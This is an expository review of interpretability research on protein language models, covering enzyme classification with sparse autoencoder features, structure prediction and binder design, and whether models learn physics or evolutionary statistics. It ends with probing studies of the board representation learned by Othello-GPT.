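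*Weird Features in Protein LLMs* argues that biological language models contain unusual features that sparse autoencoders may miss. It directly compares the activations at different positions of a protein, using the smallest ESMC model.

### A test on enzymes

If the features capture what proteins do, they should help classify enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, using 4,868 enzymes from bacteria and archaea. Biochemists give each enzyme a code. The first number gives one of seven broad classes, such as hydrolases, which use water to break bonds, and the next two narrow down the reaction. The enzymes fell into 161 of these narrower subclasses.

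The researchers fitted a regression to 3,894 of the enzymes and used it to predict the subclass of the other 974. One version used only a list of each protein's 64 strongest features, and another used the average strength of every feature. They compared the regression with two other methods. The first used BLASTp, a similarity search that biologists use routinely, to find each enzyme's closest match among the 3,894 and copied that match's subclass. The second was a regression on which strings of three amino acids each protein contains.

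| Method | First answer correct | Correct answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter strings | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| ESMC features, 64 strongest | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| ESMC features, strengths | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Both kinds of feature data | 85.6% | 90.5% |

The features did much better than the three-letter strings, so they capture more than local sequence patterns. Their advantage over BLASTp is less impressive because BLASTp was searching only 3,894 proteins. It found no match for 123 of the test proteins, but when it did find one, its first answer was right about 92% of the time. A biologist would search a far larger database and be left without a match less often. The features are most useful for proteins that have no recognisable relative with a known function. For the 123 without a match, the 64 strongest features put the right subclass in the top five 62.1%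 of the time.

Hu and colleagues also report a top-five score of 88.5% for the 64 strongest features that doesn't match their own breakdown. They divide the scores by how closely each test protein resembles the training proteins, and with the group sizes they give, the total should be about 70%. BLASTp's breakdown matches its total. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the ranking of the features above BLASTp is provisional.

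A harder test removed a whole subclass from the training data and had the regression assign its enzymes to one of the seven broad classes. Across 60 such removals, the regression was right 47.7% of the time with the features and 26.6% with the three-letter strings. Guessing at random among the seven classes would be right 14.3% of the time, although always answering "hydrolase" would probably do somewhat better, since hydrolases make up 23% of the enzymes. Hydrolases were the easiest class to identify, at 68.3%, and isomerases, which rearrange the atoms within a molecule, were the hardest, at 22.6%.

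This is better evidence that the features capture something about chemistry, because the regression had no labelled example of the subclass. It is not decisive, because enzymes in different subclasses can descend from a common ancestor and still resemble each other, and that resemblance may explain part of the success with hydrolases.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the features used to make each prediction also explain it. For hydrolases, the description of the most informative feature mentions the nucleophilic elbow, which is reassuring. But the feature's mutual information with the class is only 0.025, so it removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The regression has to combine many such weak features. A biologist who asked why an enzyme was classified as a hydrolase would get a long list of weighted features, and the recognisable one at the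 top would explain little of the prediction.

### From sequences to structures and new proteins

ESMC produces probabilities for letters. The shapes in Biohub's release come from ESMFold2, a second network that Biohub trained on top of ESMC while keeping ESMC's parameters fixed. ESMFold2 uses ESMC's activations to predict a position for every atom. It learned to do this from known structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. According to Latent Space, the training data also included structures predicted by AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's earlier program, which relies on alignments of related sequences. So ESMFold2 can run on a single sequence, but its training depended indirectly on alignments.

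Biohub calls the whole release a world model of protein biology. The parts have quite different sources of information.

| Part | What it learned from | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| ESMC | About 2.8 billion sequences | Letter probabilities and activations |
| Contact regression | 20 proteins of known structure | Weights for reading contacts from attention tables |
| Sparse autoencoder | ESMC's activations | 16,384 features |
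| Feature descriptions | GPT-5's training and Swiss-Prot records | Names for the features |
| ESMFold2 | ESMC's activations and known or predicted structures | Atomic positions |

Only the first row and the autoencoder's features count as learned from sequences alone. The contact regression comes close, because it can learn very little about folding from 20 structures. ESMFold2 could learn much more about folding from structures, because it has far more of them to train on and far more capacity.

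Two sources give some evidence of how much ESMC contributes to ESMFold2. Yoo reports that ESMFold2's accuracy rises with the amount of computation spent on training ESMC, so better letter prediction produces activations that are more useful to a structure predictor. Neurohive reports that, on antibodies bound to their targets, ESMFold2 got 50% of the complexes acceptably right from single sequences, while AlphaFold3 got 47% with alignments. Each figure has a margin of two points, so the results are close to a tie. The test also used proteins for which alignments help least, because antibodies change so fast that they have few useful relatives to align.

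The most striking results come from the laboratory. Biohub's researchers designed binders, proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, for five proteins that matter in cancer and immunology. The design method looks for a binder sequence x and a structure s of the binder attached to the target t that together make this probability high:

p(x, s) = p(s | x, t) × p(x).

ESMC supplies p(x), which is high when the sequence x resembles natural proteins. ESMFold2 supplies p(s | x, t), which is high when x is likely to form the structure s with the target t. The search starts with a blend of amino acids at each position. It adjusts the blends step by step to raise the score, gradually narrowing each one to a single amino acid.

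Biohub reports that 36–88% of the compact designs bound their target in experiments, depending on the target, as did 15–29% of the designs based on antibody fragments. Binders for one target, PD-L1, restored signalling in immune cells by blocking a pathway that cancers exploit. The successful designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so the method had not just retrieved a known binder. Neurohive reports that the experimental structure of one design differed from the predicted one by only about 1.2 ångströms.

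These experiments test the system against real molecules, which no study of features does. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, presents them as evidence of how faithful the models' world model is. They are harder to interpret as evidence of what models can learn from sequences alone, because the search favoured designs that ESMFold2 predicted would bind, and ESMFold2 had learned from structures how proteins fit together. A high hit rate by itself does not show how much of the success depends on ESMC, but running the same search without p(x), or with a structure predictor trained without ESMC, would.

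### Protein sequences in a general-purpose model

ESMC was trained only on protein sequences, whereas chatbots are trained on a great deal of text about biology. Some chatbots may also have learned from protein sequences directly. In November 2026, Tu tested this in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* by having language models continue the sequences of 668 little-studied bacterial and archaeal proteins. The proteins came from 167 families of unknown function. No family had a solved structure or more than three papers, and no protein had a close relative in the main public database.

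Tu cut each protein at five points and scored the first amino acid that a model wrote after each cut. The control was a copy of the protein with its amino acids shuffled. A model that relied only on how common each amino acid is should do equally well on both. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. The table gives this difference, averaged over families, for some of the models.

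| Model | Kind | Real minus shuffled, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General-purpose | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein, reads left to right | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein, reads left to right | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General-purpose | 8.9 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | Protein, normally sees both sides | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 2.9 |

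ESM-2 scored low because it was trained to fill gaps, but here it was given only what came before the cut. When Tu gave it both sides, it scored 34.6. None of the general-purpose models from other companies scored above 2.9.

Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its recent models on many protein sequences. The Claude models did better on families with more known members, as protein language models do, and they succeeded even on families that no paper had discussed. Both results are hard to explain if the models learned about proteins only from prose. Tu also tested 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that shared less than 50% of their sequence with any earlier relative. The latest Claude models still predicted these proteins, so the models can't have been reproducing memorized copies, though they may have drawn on more distant relatives.

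Claude can also explain in words why oppositely charged amino acids attract each other, which ESM-1b can't. Tu's test doesn't show whether Claude uses that knowledge when it predicts the next amino acid. The network could store knowledge from text and knowledge from sequences without either affecting the other, and the effect of family size suggests that the predictions depend mostly on the knowledge from sequences.

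By contrast, OpenAI's models score close to zero on Tu's test, yet *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that they can design new protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and general-purpose code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, although specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. The models' written reasoning draws on mathematics, physics and chemistry. A working binder can therefore come from a model with almost no grasp of the statistics of natural sequences or from a system built on those statistics, so success alone does not show which kind of knowledge produced it.

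## Whether protein models have learned physics or the record of evolution

A folding protein has no access to its relatives' sequences. It moves among possible shapes under the forces between its own atoms and the surrounding water, and it spends most of its time in shapes with low energy. In physics,

probability of a shape ∝ exp(−E / kT),

where E is the energy of the shape, T is the temperature and k is a constant. A shape whose energy is 3 kT lower than another's is about 20 times as common. One hypothesis is that protein language models have learned something equivalent to this calculation, so that they can work out which shape of a given chain is stable. The rival hypothesis is that they have stored statistics about which amino acids occur together in surviving proteins, and predict a new protein's contacts by recognising what it resembles.

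The two hypotheses lead to different expectations in several tests.

| Test | If the model has learned physics | If it has stored the record of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| A protein with few relatives in the training data | About as accurate as for other proteins | Less accurate |
| A natural protein with a segment missing | A different shape, or none, if the rest is no longer stable | The usual shape with a piece cut out |
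| A mutation that evolution never tried | Follows the effect on stability | Follows what relatives tolerate |
| A stable protein built from unfamiliar parts | Accurate contacts | Few or wrong contacts |

Evidence about how protein models depend on related proteins in their training data favours the view that they have learned the record of evolution rather than physics. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that ESM-2 does better on proteins with more relatives in its training data, whatever the size of the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that models trained without a group of proteins predict that group's long-range contacts worse. These results don't settle the matter, because a model could know some physics and still rely on relatives for what that physics doesn't cover.

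### The pairwise model of a protein family

The record hypothesis has an exact form, which is older than protein language models. Marks and colleagues and the makers of Gremlin used it to predict contacts from an alignment. It gives each sequence x in a family the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) exp( Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ).

The first sum runs over positions, and hᵢ measures how strongly position i favours each amino acid. The second runs over pairs of positions, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ represents which combinations occur more or less often than those separate preferences would suggest. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula looks like the physical formula for shapes, and researchers call the negative of the exponent an energy. But it compares sequences in one family, whereas the physical formula compares shapes of one sequence.

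In a simplified version of the earlier example, positions 12 and 80 each hold either a positive or a negative amino acid, with no preference for either. The coupling is 1 for opposite charges and −1 for like charges, so each opposite pair is e², or about 7.4, times as common as each like pair. To score the two positions as a possible contact, researchers square the four entries in their coupling table, add them and take the square root, which here gives √4 = 2. A real table has 400 entries, one for each combination of the 20 amino acids.

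Some positions get high scores with almost every other position, often for reasons that have nothing to do with contact. A correction removes this background:

corrected score = score − (total for i × total for j) / total for the whole table.

If the scores for position 12 add up to 40, those for position 80 add up to 10, and the whole table adds up to 200, the correction is 2, which reduces the pair's score from 2 to 0. If the scores for each position added up to 10 instead, the correction would be 0.5 and the pair would keep a score of 1.5. The pairs with the highest corrected scores are the predicted contacts.

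Fitting the model means finding the preferences and couplings that make the family's known sequences most probable, with a penalty on large values. A faster approximation starts from a table C of how the letters at all positions vary together across N sequences, and computes

W = −(C + (4.5/√N) I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and W contains the couplings. Inverting the table separates direct links from indirect ones. None of these calculations refers to atoms, forces or water.

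### Reading couplings out of a language model

ESM-2 has no coupling table to inspect, so Zhang and colleagues devised a way to extract one, the categorical Jacobian. They run the model on a protein and record its score for every amino acid at every position, meaning the number from which it computes the probability. Then they change one letter, run the model again and record how all the scores shift:

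J[i, a, j, b] = score of b at j when position i holds a − score of b at j in the original.

Doing this for every letter at every position of a 200-letter protein takes 4,000 runs and produces 16 million numbers.

The method gives the following results for the charged pair, where the original has a positive amino acid at position 12. Centring means subtracting each column's average.

| Amino acid placed at 12 | Shift for positive at 80 | Shift for negative at 80 | Centred, positive at 80 | Centred, negative at 80 |
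|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (original) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Negative | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The centred values are exactly the pairwise model's couplings. For ESM-2, the researchers also average the effect of position i on j with that of j on i. They then score and correct the pairs as they would for a protein family, which turns the table into a contact map without training on known structures.

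They compared the methods on 1,431 proteins, taking half as many long-range predictions for each protein as it has amino acids. On average, 80% of the predictions from ESM-2's Jacobian were right, compared with 67% for the family model and 87% for a contact regression trained on known structures. The individual couplings also resembled those of the family models, and the resemblance grew with the size of the language model up to 150 million parameters, then levelled off.

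So ESM-2 behaves much as if it stored a coupling table for each family. By itself, this isn't evidence that it hasn't learned physics. A model that calculated the attraction between charges would also predict a different amino acid at position 80 after a change at position 12, and its couplings would resemble the family's because physics helped to produce the family.

### Proteins with missing segments

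A more direct test uses proteins whose sequence is familiar but whose physics has changed. Cells can make several versions of a protein, called isoforms, from one gene by leaving out parts of the genetic message. Zhang and colleagues collected 18 isoforms that lack part of a folded region. One is a version of human myoglobin, a protein that binds oxygen in muscle, without its first two helices.

In complete myoglobin, those helices cover a patch of amino acids that avoid water. Removing them would expose the patch, which takes energy, so the remaining chain would probably unfold or rearrange. But three structure predictors gave it nearly the shape it has in the complete protein. Their predictions differed from that shape by 0.81 ångströms for ESMFold, which uses ESM-2's activations, 1.01 for OmegaFold, which uses another language model, and 0.49 for AlphaFold2. For many of the other isoforms,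 the predictors also gave fairly high confidence to a shape that left water-avoiding patches exposed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the real shapes of these isoforms. The test also evaluates the structure predictors more directly than ESM-2. The predictors learned from experimental structures, and a protein with no stable shape rarely yields one, so they may return a compact shape even when the activations contain signs of instability. AlphaFold2's failure suggests that the problem isn't specific to language models. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026), a review of what biological models have learned, reports that AlphaFold2 also largely fails to predict how a single destabilising mutation damages a structure.

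### Contacts from pairs of motifs

If ESM-2 relies on stored statistics, it could store them for each protein family and look up the whole protein, or it could store pairs of short stretches that tend to touch and reuse them across families. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two stretches of 11 amino acids that touch in ESM-2's usual contact map. They then revealed more amino acids, either next to the two stretches or at random positions. ESM-2 should be able to recognise a whole family from scattered amino acids, but it should need the neighbouring ones to recognise a stored pair.

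The neighbouring letters were about three times as effective when the centres of the two stretches were 15 positions apart, and about 2.5 times as effective at longer distances. Half of the closer pairs regained their contacts with about 16 extra letters beside each stretch. Pairs 50 to 100 positions apart needed 22, and those further apart needed 30. ESM-2 therefore seems to estimate something like

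P(contact between a and b | letters near a, letters near b).

In SusD, a protein that binds starch, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices about 200 positions apart when it had 13 extra letters on each side, and the complete contact when it had 14. Among the pairs that regained their contacts, between 64% and 82%, depending on the distance, had a similar jump. A sudden jump fits a model that recognizes a familiar pattern better than one that gradually adds up forces. But hiding a letter only withholds the identity of the amino acid, so a model that used physics would also make uncertain predictions until it had enough of the letters.

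Storing motifs would also take fewer parameters. A full pairwise model of a 256-letter protein has about 13 million couplings, so 20,000 families would need 261 billion. If each position has only four contacts, and each contact is counted once, the total falls to about 4 billion, which is close to the size at which ESM-2's improvement tapers off, around 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues don't rule out that ESM-2 also recognises whole folds, since a revealed stretch of sequence may be enough to identify the protein.

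Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, found a similar bias towards small neighbourhoods with a different method. They compared each amino acid's nearest neighbours in the folded protein with its nearest neighbours among the model's activations. The match was best for about 2 or 8 neighbours and got worse for larger groups. Because these neighbours were close in space, not necessarily in the sequence, the result is weaker evidence about which letters the model needs as input.

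### From motifs to families

Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, used the sudden jumps to look for the features responsible. They tested the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on two proteins. For MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, revealing two more letters raised the recovery of a contact from 0.02 to 0.58, where 1 matches the prediction from the full sequence. For DNA topoisomerase 2, which untangles DNA, revealing four more letters raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

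The two inputs for each protein are almost identical, so differences between their activations are likely to matter for the contact. The researchers ran the model on the input with more letters and replaced one feature at one position with its value from the other input. If recovery fell, the feature contributed. They ranked more than 10 million combinations of feature and position and found that 2,401 were enough to keep 70% of the recovery in MetXA, and 1,801 were enough for topoisomerase.

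Of the features the researchers could label, many in layer 4 responded to a short pattern, such as an isoleucine two positions further along. Many in layers 8 to 16 responded to proteins containing a particular domain, a section of protein that folds as a unit and recurs in many proteins. To test whether the early features act through the later ones, the researchers set an early feature to its value from the input with fewer letters and noted how a later feature changed. They then changed only the later feature, by the same amount, in a new run. This changed contact recovery, so the short-pattern features affect it partly through the domain features.

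This gives whole families a larger role than the account Zhang and colleagues prefer, but the two are compatible, because local patterns could identify the domain and the domain could supply the expected contact. Either way, the model would be using stored information about what similar proteins look like.

The evidence for this circuit is limited. Many of the motifs consist of one amino acid at a fixed distance. In layer 8 of MetXA, removing features for unrelated domains did about four times as much damage as removing the one for MetXA's own domain. Nainani and colleagues think the model may be cross-checking related folds, but the labels could also fail to capture what these features do. For topoisomerase, the part of layer 8 that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct was alone enough to reach roughly the 70% threshold, so the method couldn't explain that layer.

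*Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that, in the models' embeddings, shuffled sequences from the same family are about as similar to each other as the real ones are. A family detector may therefore respond partly to how common each amino acid is. But amino acid frequencies can't explain the jumps, because revealing two or four letters hardly changes them.

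### Proteins with renamed amino acids

Batra and Keluskar tested the link with coevolution by renaming amino acids consistently throughout a protein family, for example changing every K to W. They proved that a pairwise model fitted to the renamed alignment predicts the same contacts as before, because the same positions still vary together. When all 20 amino acids were randomly renamed, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 retained only 1.5% of its strongest predictions, averaged over nine proteins.

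This result is consistent with the finding that ESM-2 stores coevolution. The family model gets a new fit on the renamed alignment, while ESM-2 sees one renamed sequence and has to use what it stored under the old names. A model that had stored a table of couplings would fail this test, and so would one that knew chemistry perfectly but wasn't told that W now stood for lysine. Random renaming therefore can't show whether a model has learned physics or the record of evolution.

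The result is more informative for MSA Transformer, a language model that takes a whole alignment as input. It could in principle have inferred the couplings from the renamed alignment alone, but it kept only about 15% of its contacts.

Renaming within groups of similar amino acids, such as exchanging lysine and arginine, was much less harmful. ESM-2 kept 66% of its contacts on average. In cytochrome c, this renaming changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved 70% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same positions preserved about 1%. The model therefore generalises to sequences that occur nowhere in nature when the exchanged amino acids are chemically similar. Physics could explain this, but the evolutionary record could too, because the researchers took their groups from a standard table of which amino acids replace each other in related proteins. The results also varied widely,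 and in one small protein, protein G, only 7% of the contacts survived.

### Lower loss and the effects of mutations

If a model improves at predicting letters by learning physics, it should also improve at predicting which mutations do harm. The usual method compares two probabilities:

mutation score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid).

If a model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.6 and the replacement 0.03, the score is about −3, which suggests a harmful change. Laboratories can check such scores with deep mutational scanning, in which they make a very large number of variants of one protein and measure how well each works.

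*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with the results of 154 of these experiments. Larger versions of ESM-2 gave natural sequences higher probabilities, but the version with 650 million parameters predicted mutation effects better than the versions with 3 billion and 15 billion. Across many kinds of model, accuracy was highest when the typical probability given to the natural amino acid was about 0.3, a loss of roughly 1.7 bits, and fell as that probability moved away from 0.3 in either direction.

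About 20% of mutations in PTEN, a protein that helps prevent tumours, are clearly harmful. A version of ESM-2 with 150 million parameters reproduced this split between harmful and harmless mutations, and its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for the smallest and largest versions. The smallest gave similar probabilities to many amino acids at nearly every position, so few mutations scored as clearly harmful. The largest gave the naturally occurring amino acid a probability near 1 at almost every position, so nearly every mutation scored as harmful.

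As the record hypothesis predicts, accuracy depended on how closely a model's probabilities matched the pattern of conservation that family models measure among the protein's relatives. Chance also mattered. Among five copies of an older model that differed only in their random starting points, one gave the amino acids of a protein called Mafg a typical probability of 0.33 and another gave them 0.10, although the protein's physics was the same.

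These results count against the idea that lower loss always brings a better model of what produced the data, but they don't show that the largest models have learned less about proteins. When a model gives the original amino acid a probability near 1, its raw probabilities are a poor guide to differences among the alternatives. Hou and colleagues note that larger models tend to do better after further training on measured mutation effects, so these models may contain useful information that the usual score misses.

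### Ancestral proteins

Biologists can infer the sequences of extinct proteins from their living descendants, using a family tree and a statistical model of how amino acids change. Many of these reconstructed proteins fold and work when made in the laboratory, and some are unusually stable. *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (Kantroo, Wagner and Machta, 2024) found that a score based on a language model's probabilities ranks reconstructed ancestors as fitter than living sequences. If the ancestors rank higher because the model detects their stability, this would be evidence that it has learned physics.

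A simpler explanation is that a reconstruction may just look typical, since it tends to contain the amino acids most common among the descendants. Evan Kiefl, Isabel Nocedal and Ryan York tested this in Arcadia Science's *Do protein language models understand evolution?* (2025). They reconstructed ancestors of two enzymes, ADA1 and yeast isomaltase, and measured how well ESM-2 predicted each amino acid from the rest of the sequence. For comparison, they built consensus sequences from the most common amino acid at each position among an ancestor's descendants.

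ESM-2 often scored reconstructed ancestral proteins as more plausible than their living descendants. Consensus sequences, which use the most common amino acid at each position, often scored better than living ones too, so typicality explains part of the effect. But the reconstructions scored better than the consensus for recent ancestors of ADA1 and for nearly all ancestors of isomaltase, so the scores must also depend on something else, such as which amino acids occur together.

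For the oldest ancestors of ADA1, the preference often reversed. Their reconstructions are less certain, so the model may have been detecting errors in them, or it may simply favour sequences closer to its training data. The results also depended heavily on model size. The smallest versions of ESM-2 showed little preference between ancestors of different ages, while the largest strongly favoured recent ancestors over the oldest. The study didn't measure the stability of these proteins, so it can't show whether ESM-2 prefers more stable ones.

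Protein models seem to store which combinations of amino acids survived evolution, but much less about which proteins descended from which. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that comparing embeddings consistently failed to recover the family trees of proteins, even for models that predict amino acids and contacts well.

### Proteins without a single fixed shape

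Physics determines how a protein divides its time among shapes, and some proteins have no single dominant shape. Disordered proteins keep changing shape, and fold-switching proteins have more than one stable fold. Knotted proteins have a stable shape, but the chain passes through a loop of itself. A model of folding should treat these three kinds of protein very differently.

*Protein Language Models Encode Evolutionary Grammar but Conflate Topological and Thermodynamic Phases* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined how ESM-2 arranges 11,068 proteins in its activations. ESM-2 separated natural proteins from random sequences and ordered them by chemical composition, but it mixed up disordered, fold-switching and knotted proteins, which often have similar sequence statistics. SaProt, a related model that also takes local structure as input, did somewhat better on proteins with unusual but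 fixed shapes, though it still failed on those with several states.

The overall arrangement of proteins in the activations is a coarse test, because two kinds of protein can lie close together and still differ along some direction that a probe could find. ESMC also has many features that respond to disordered regions. The result shows that physical state isn't the main thing that organises ESM-2's activations, but the information could still be present. The result does agree with Zhang and colleagues' report that ESM-2 poorly predicts multiple stable shapes within a family.

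### How much physics the record contains

Cai and colleagues conclude that a protein language model that predicts contacts has no representation of the forces that drive folding. The evidence does not support a conclusion this strong, because nobody has searched these models thoroughly for such a representation. Selection also favours proteins that fold, so the evolutionary record contains information about stability.

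The models clearly learn some of that information, since their embeddings group chemically similar amino acids. Hou and colleagues found that the amino acids that models give high probabilities tend to be buried inside the protein, where mutations are most likely to destabilise it. A model could use these regularities without calculating energies, just as people can use the rule that oil and water separate.

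A library of motifs may also amount to a partial theory of proteins. It captures which local patterns fit together, applies across families, and can describe new proteins made from old parts. Like Kepler's ellipses, it can be accurate within its range without including the force that produces the pattern. It would also fail in the way the isoforms suggest. When myoglobin loses two helices, the remaining motifs still match each other, and recognizing that the shape is no longer stable requires an account of the whole molecule.

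The best argument that models go beyond recall is that they can design new proteins. ProGen, a language model that writes proteins from left to right, produced artificial versions of the enzyme lysozyme that worked in the laboratory. ESM3 produced a fluorescent protein distant from any known natural one, and Biohub's binders are another example. But a protein that is new as a whole can still consist of familiar motifs, and ESM3 learned from structures as well as sequences.

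Some researchers go further and look for physical laws in the models' activations. The ProtGenesis paper, *Can protein language models reveal the physical rules of protein?*, traces how a protein's embedding moves as amino acids join the chain, and describes abrupt moves as phase transitions. Calling these moves physical assumes that distances between embeddings correspond to distances between physical states, which is the point in dispute.

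### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

A decisive experiment needs two groups of proteins. The first would contain familiar pairs of motifs but be unstable, for example because a missing segment exposes the protein's core. The second would be stable but built from pairs of motifs that are absent from the training data. To ensure that these pairs are absent, researchers would have to train a new model after removing every sequence that contained them, since removing only close relatives could leave the same pairs in other families.

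The laboratory would then measure which proteins fold and into what shape. A model that had learned physics should predict that the familiar proteins are unstable and identify the contacts in the unfamiliar ones. A model that relied on the evolutionary record should predict the usual contacts for the familiar proteins, even though they no longer fold, and miss contacts in the unfamiliar ones that do.

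The choice of readout affects the result, because a structure predictor may add information of its own and amino-acid probabilities may not reflect what the model has learned. Researchers could fit a small regression from the model's activations to measured stability, using a few unrelated proteins, and apply it unchanged to both groups. Fitting the same regression to the activations of a network with random parameters would show how much of the accuracy comes from amino-acid composition alone.

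Artificial proteins also tend to have unusually regular sequences, which could make the stable ones easy to spot. Failed designs from the same method would be a good control. Cai and colleagues cite a study of 614 artificial proteins in which structure predictors' confidence scores poorly separated the designs that worked from those that failed. It would still be worth running the same test on a sequence-only model's activations. If a model passed, researchers could look for an internal quantity that rises and falls with the measured energy, change it, and see whether the predicted amino acids change as physics requires.

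## What models of board games and human text represent

A short program can work out the whole Othello board from the list of moves. This makes it clear which hidden quantities a good model of the game should contain, which is hard to say exactly for proteins. Researchers can therefore compare an Othello model's activations with the true board in any position.

### Reading and editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. They used one symbol for each of the 60 squares that players can fill, since the four central squares start occupied. They did not give the network the rules or any description of the board. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on championship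 games and 93% for an untrained network.

To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another version only on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Different openings can lead to the same board, so this test rules out memorising whole games more firmly than memorising boards.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks got the error down to 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on the untrained network, so the probes weren't simply computing the board themselves.

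The researchers also tested whether Othello-GPT used this board. They adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, where memorised games would be no help, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

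### How the network stores the board

The failure of the linear probes depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with about 75% under the black and white labels.

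Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is and −1 for an opponent's disc, and another is 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when the product of the two numbers is 1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of these numbers, not their product, so it can't recover the colour. About half the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colours of the discs on the rest would score about 75%, as the linear colour probes did.

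The new labels also made editing easier. Adding a single direction to the activations at each layer changed a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors on average. The network's representation of the board had looked complicated only because researchers had described discs by colour. Colour matters less for predicting moves because a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

Even this code treats each square separately. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the observation that squares and their contents are distinct concepts. Its probe gives every square s a list of numbers r and every possible content c a list f, and calculates

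score(s, c) = rₛᵀ M f_c,

where M is a table of numbers computed from the activations. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, fitted a probe of this kind to Othello-GPT. It read 99.2% of squares correctly, almost as many as separate linear probes, with 58% as many parameters. The network's code for "mine" on one square therefore has something in common with its code for "mine" on another.

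If a network uses an internal board, that board should also be separable from the symbols for the moves. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained transformers on pairs of games, one of which paired ordinary Othello with a copy whose square names were scrambled. The probe directions for these two games looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but rotating one set raised the similarity to 0.98. Random directions reached only 0.68 after the same treatment. The transformer had trained on both vocabularies and learned the same structure for both. ESM-2, which could no longer predict contacts when Batra and Keluskar renamed the amino acids, had never trained on renamed proteins.

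In another pair, trapped discs disappeared instead of changing colour. Probes trained on one of these games could edit the transformer's representation of the board in the other almost as well as probes trained on that other game. The transformer therefore represented the board in much the same way under both sets of rules.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but their error rates were 2.8% to 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard then rotated the activations of one model to match another's and found cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.97. They regard this as stronger evidence of a learned board than the earlier probes.

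It seems weaker to me for this question only because the comparison was between models rather than between a model and the true board.

Two models that had learned the same shortcuts would also be highly similar. The compared models had trained on only 20,000 games each, and on random games they chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Models can therefore be highly similar without representing the board accurately.

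### A board computed by many local rules

None of these studies explains how Othello-GPT computes the board state. A person would start from the opening position and flip the trapped discs after each move. Othello-GPT can't carry out these updates one after another, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a research report from 2024, proposes that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, follows the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This is often right, because a move at A4 can capture discs along the row. When the move captured discs in another direction, the rule is wrong and later layers have to correct it. The neuron applies the rule only to this row.

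Other neurons help compute legal moves from the board state. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as a line of opposing discs with one of the mover's own at the far end. For about 75% of these patterns, the researchers found a neuron in the middle layers that detected the pattern, or a small group of patterns for the same move, almost perfectly. Some neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which helps because corner squares are almost never legal early in the game.

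Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons.

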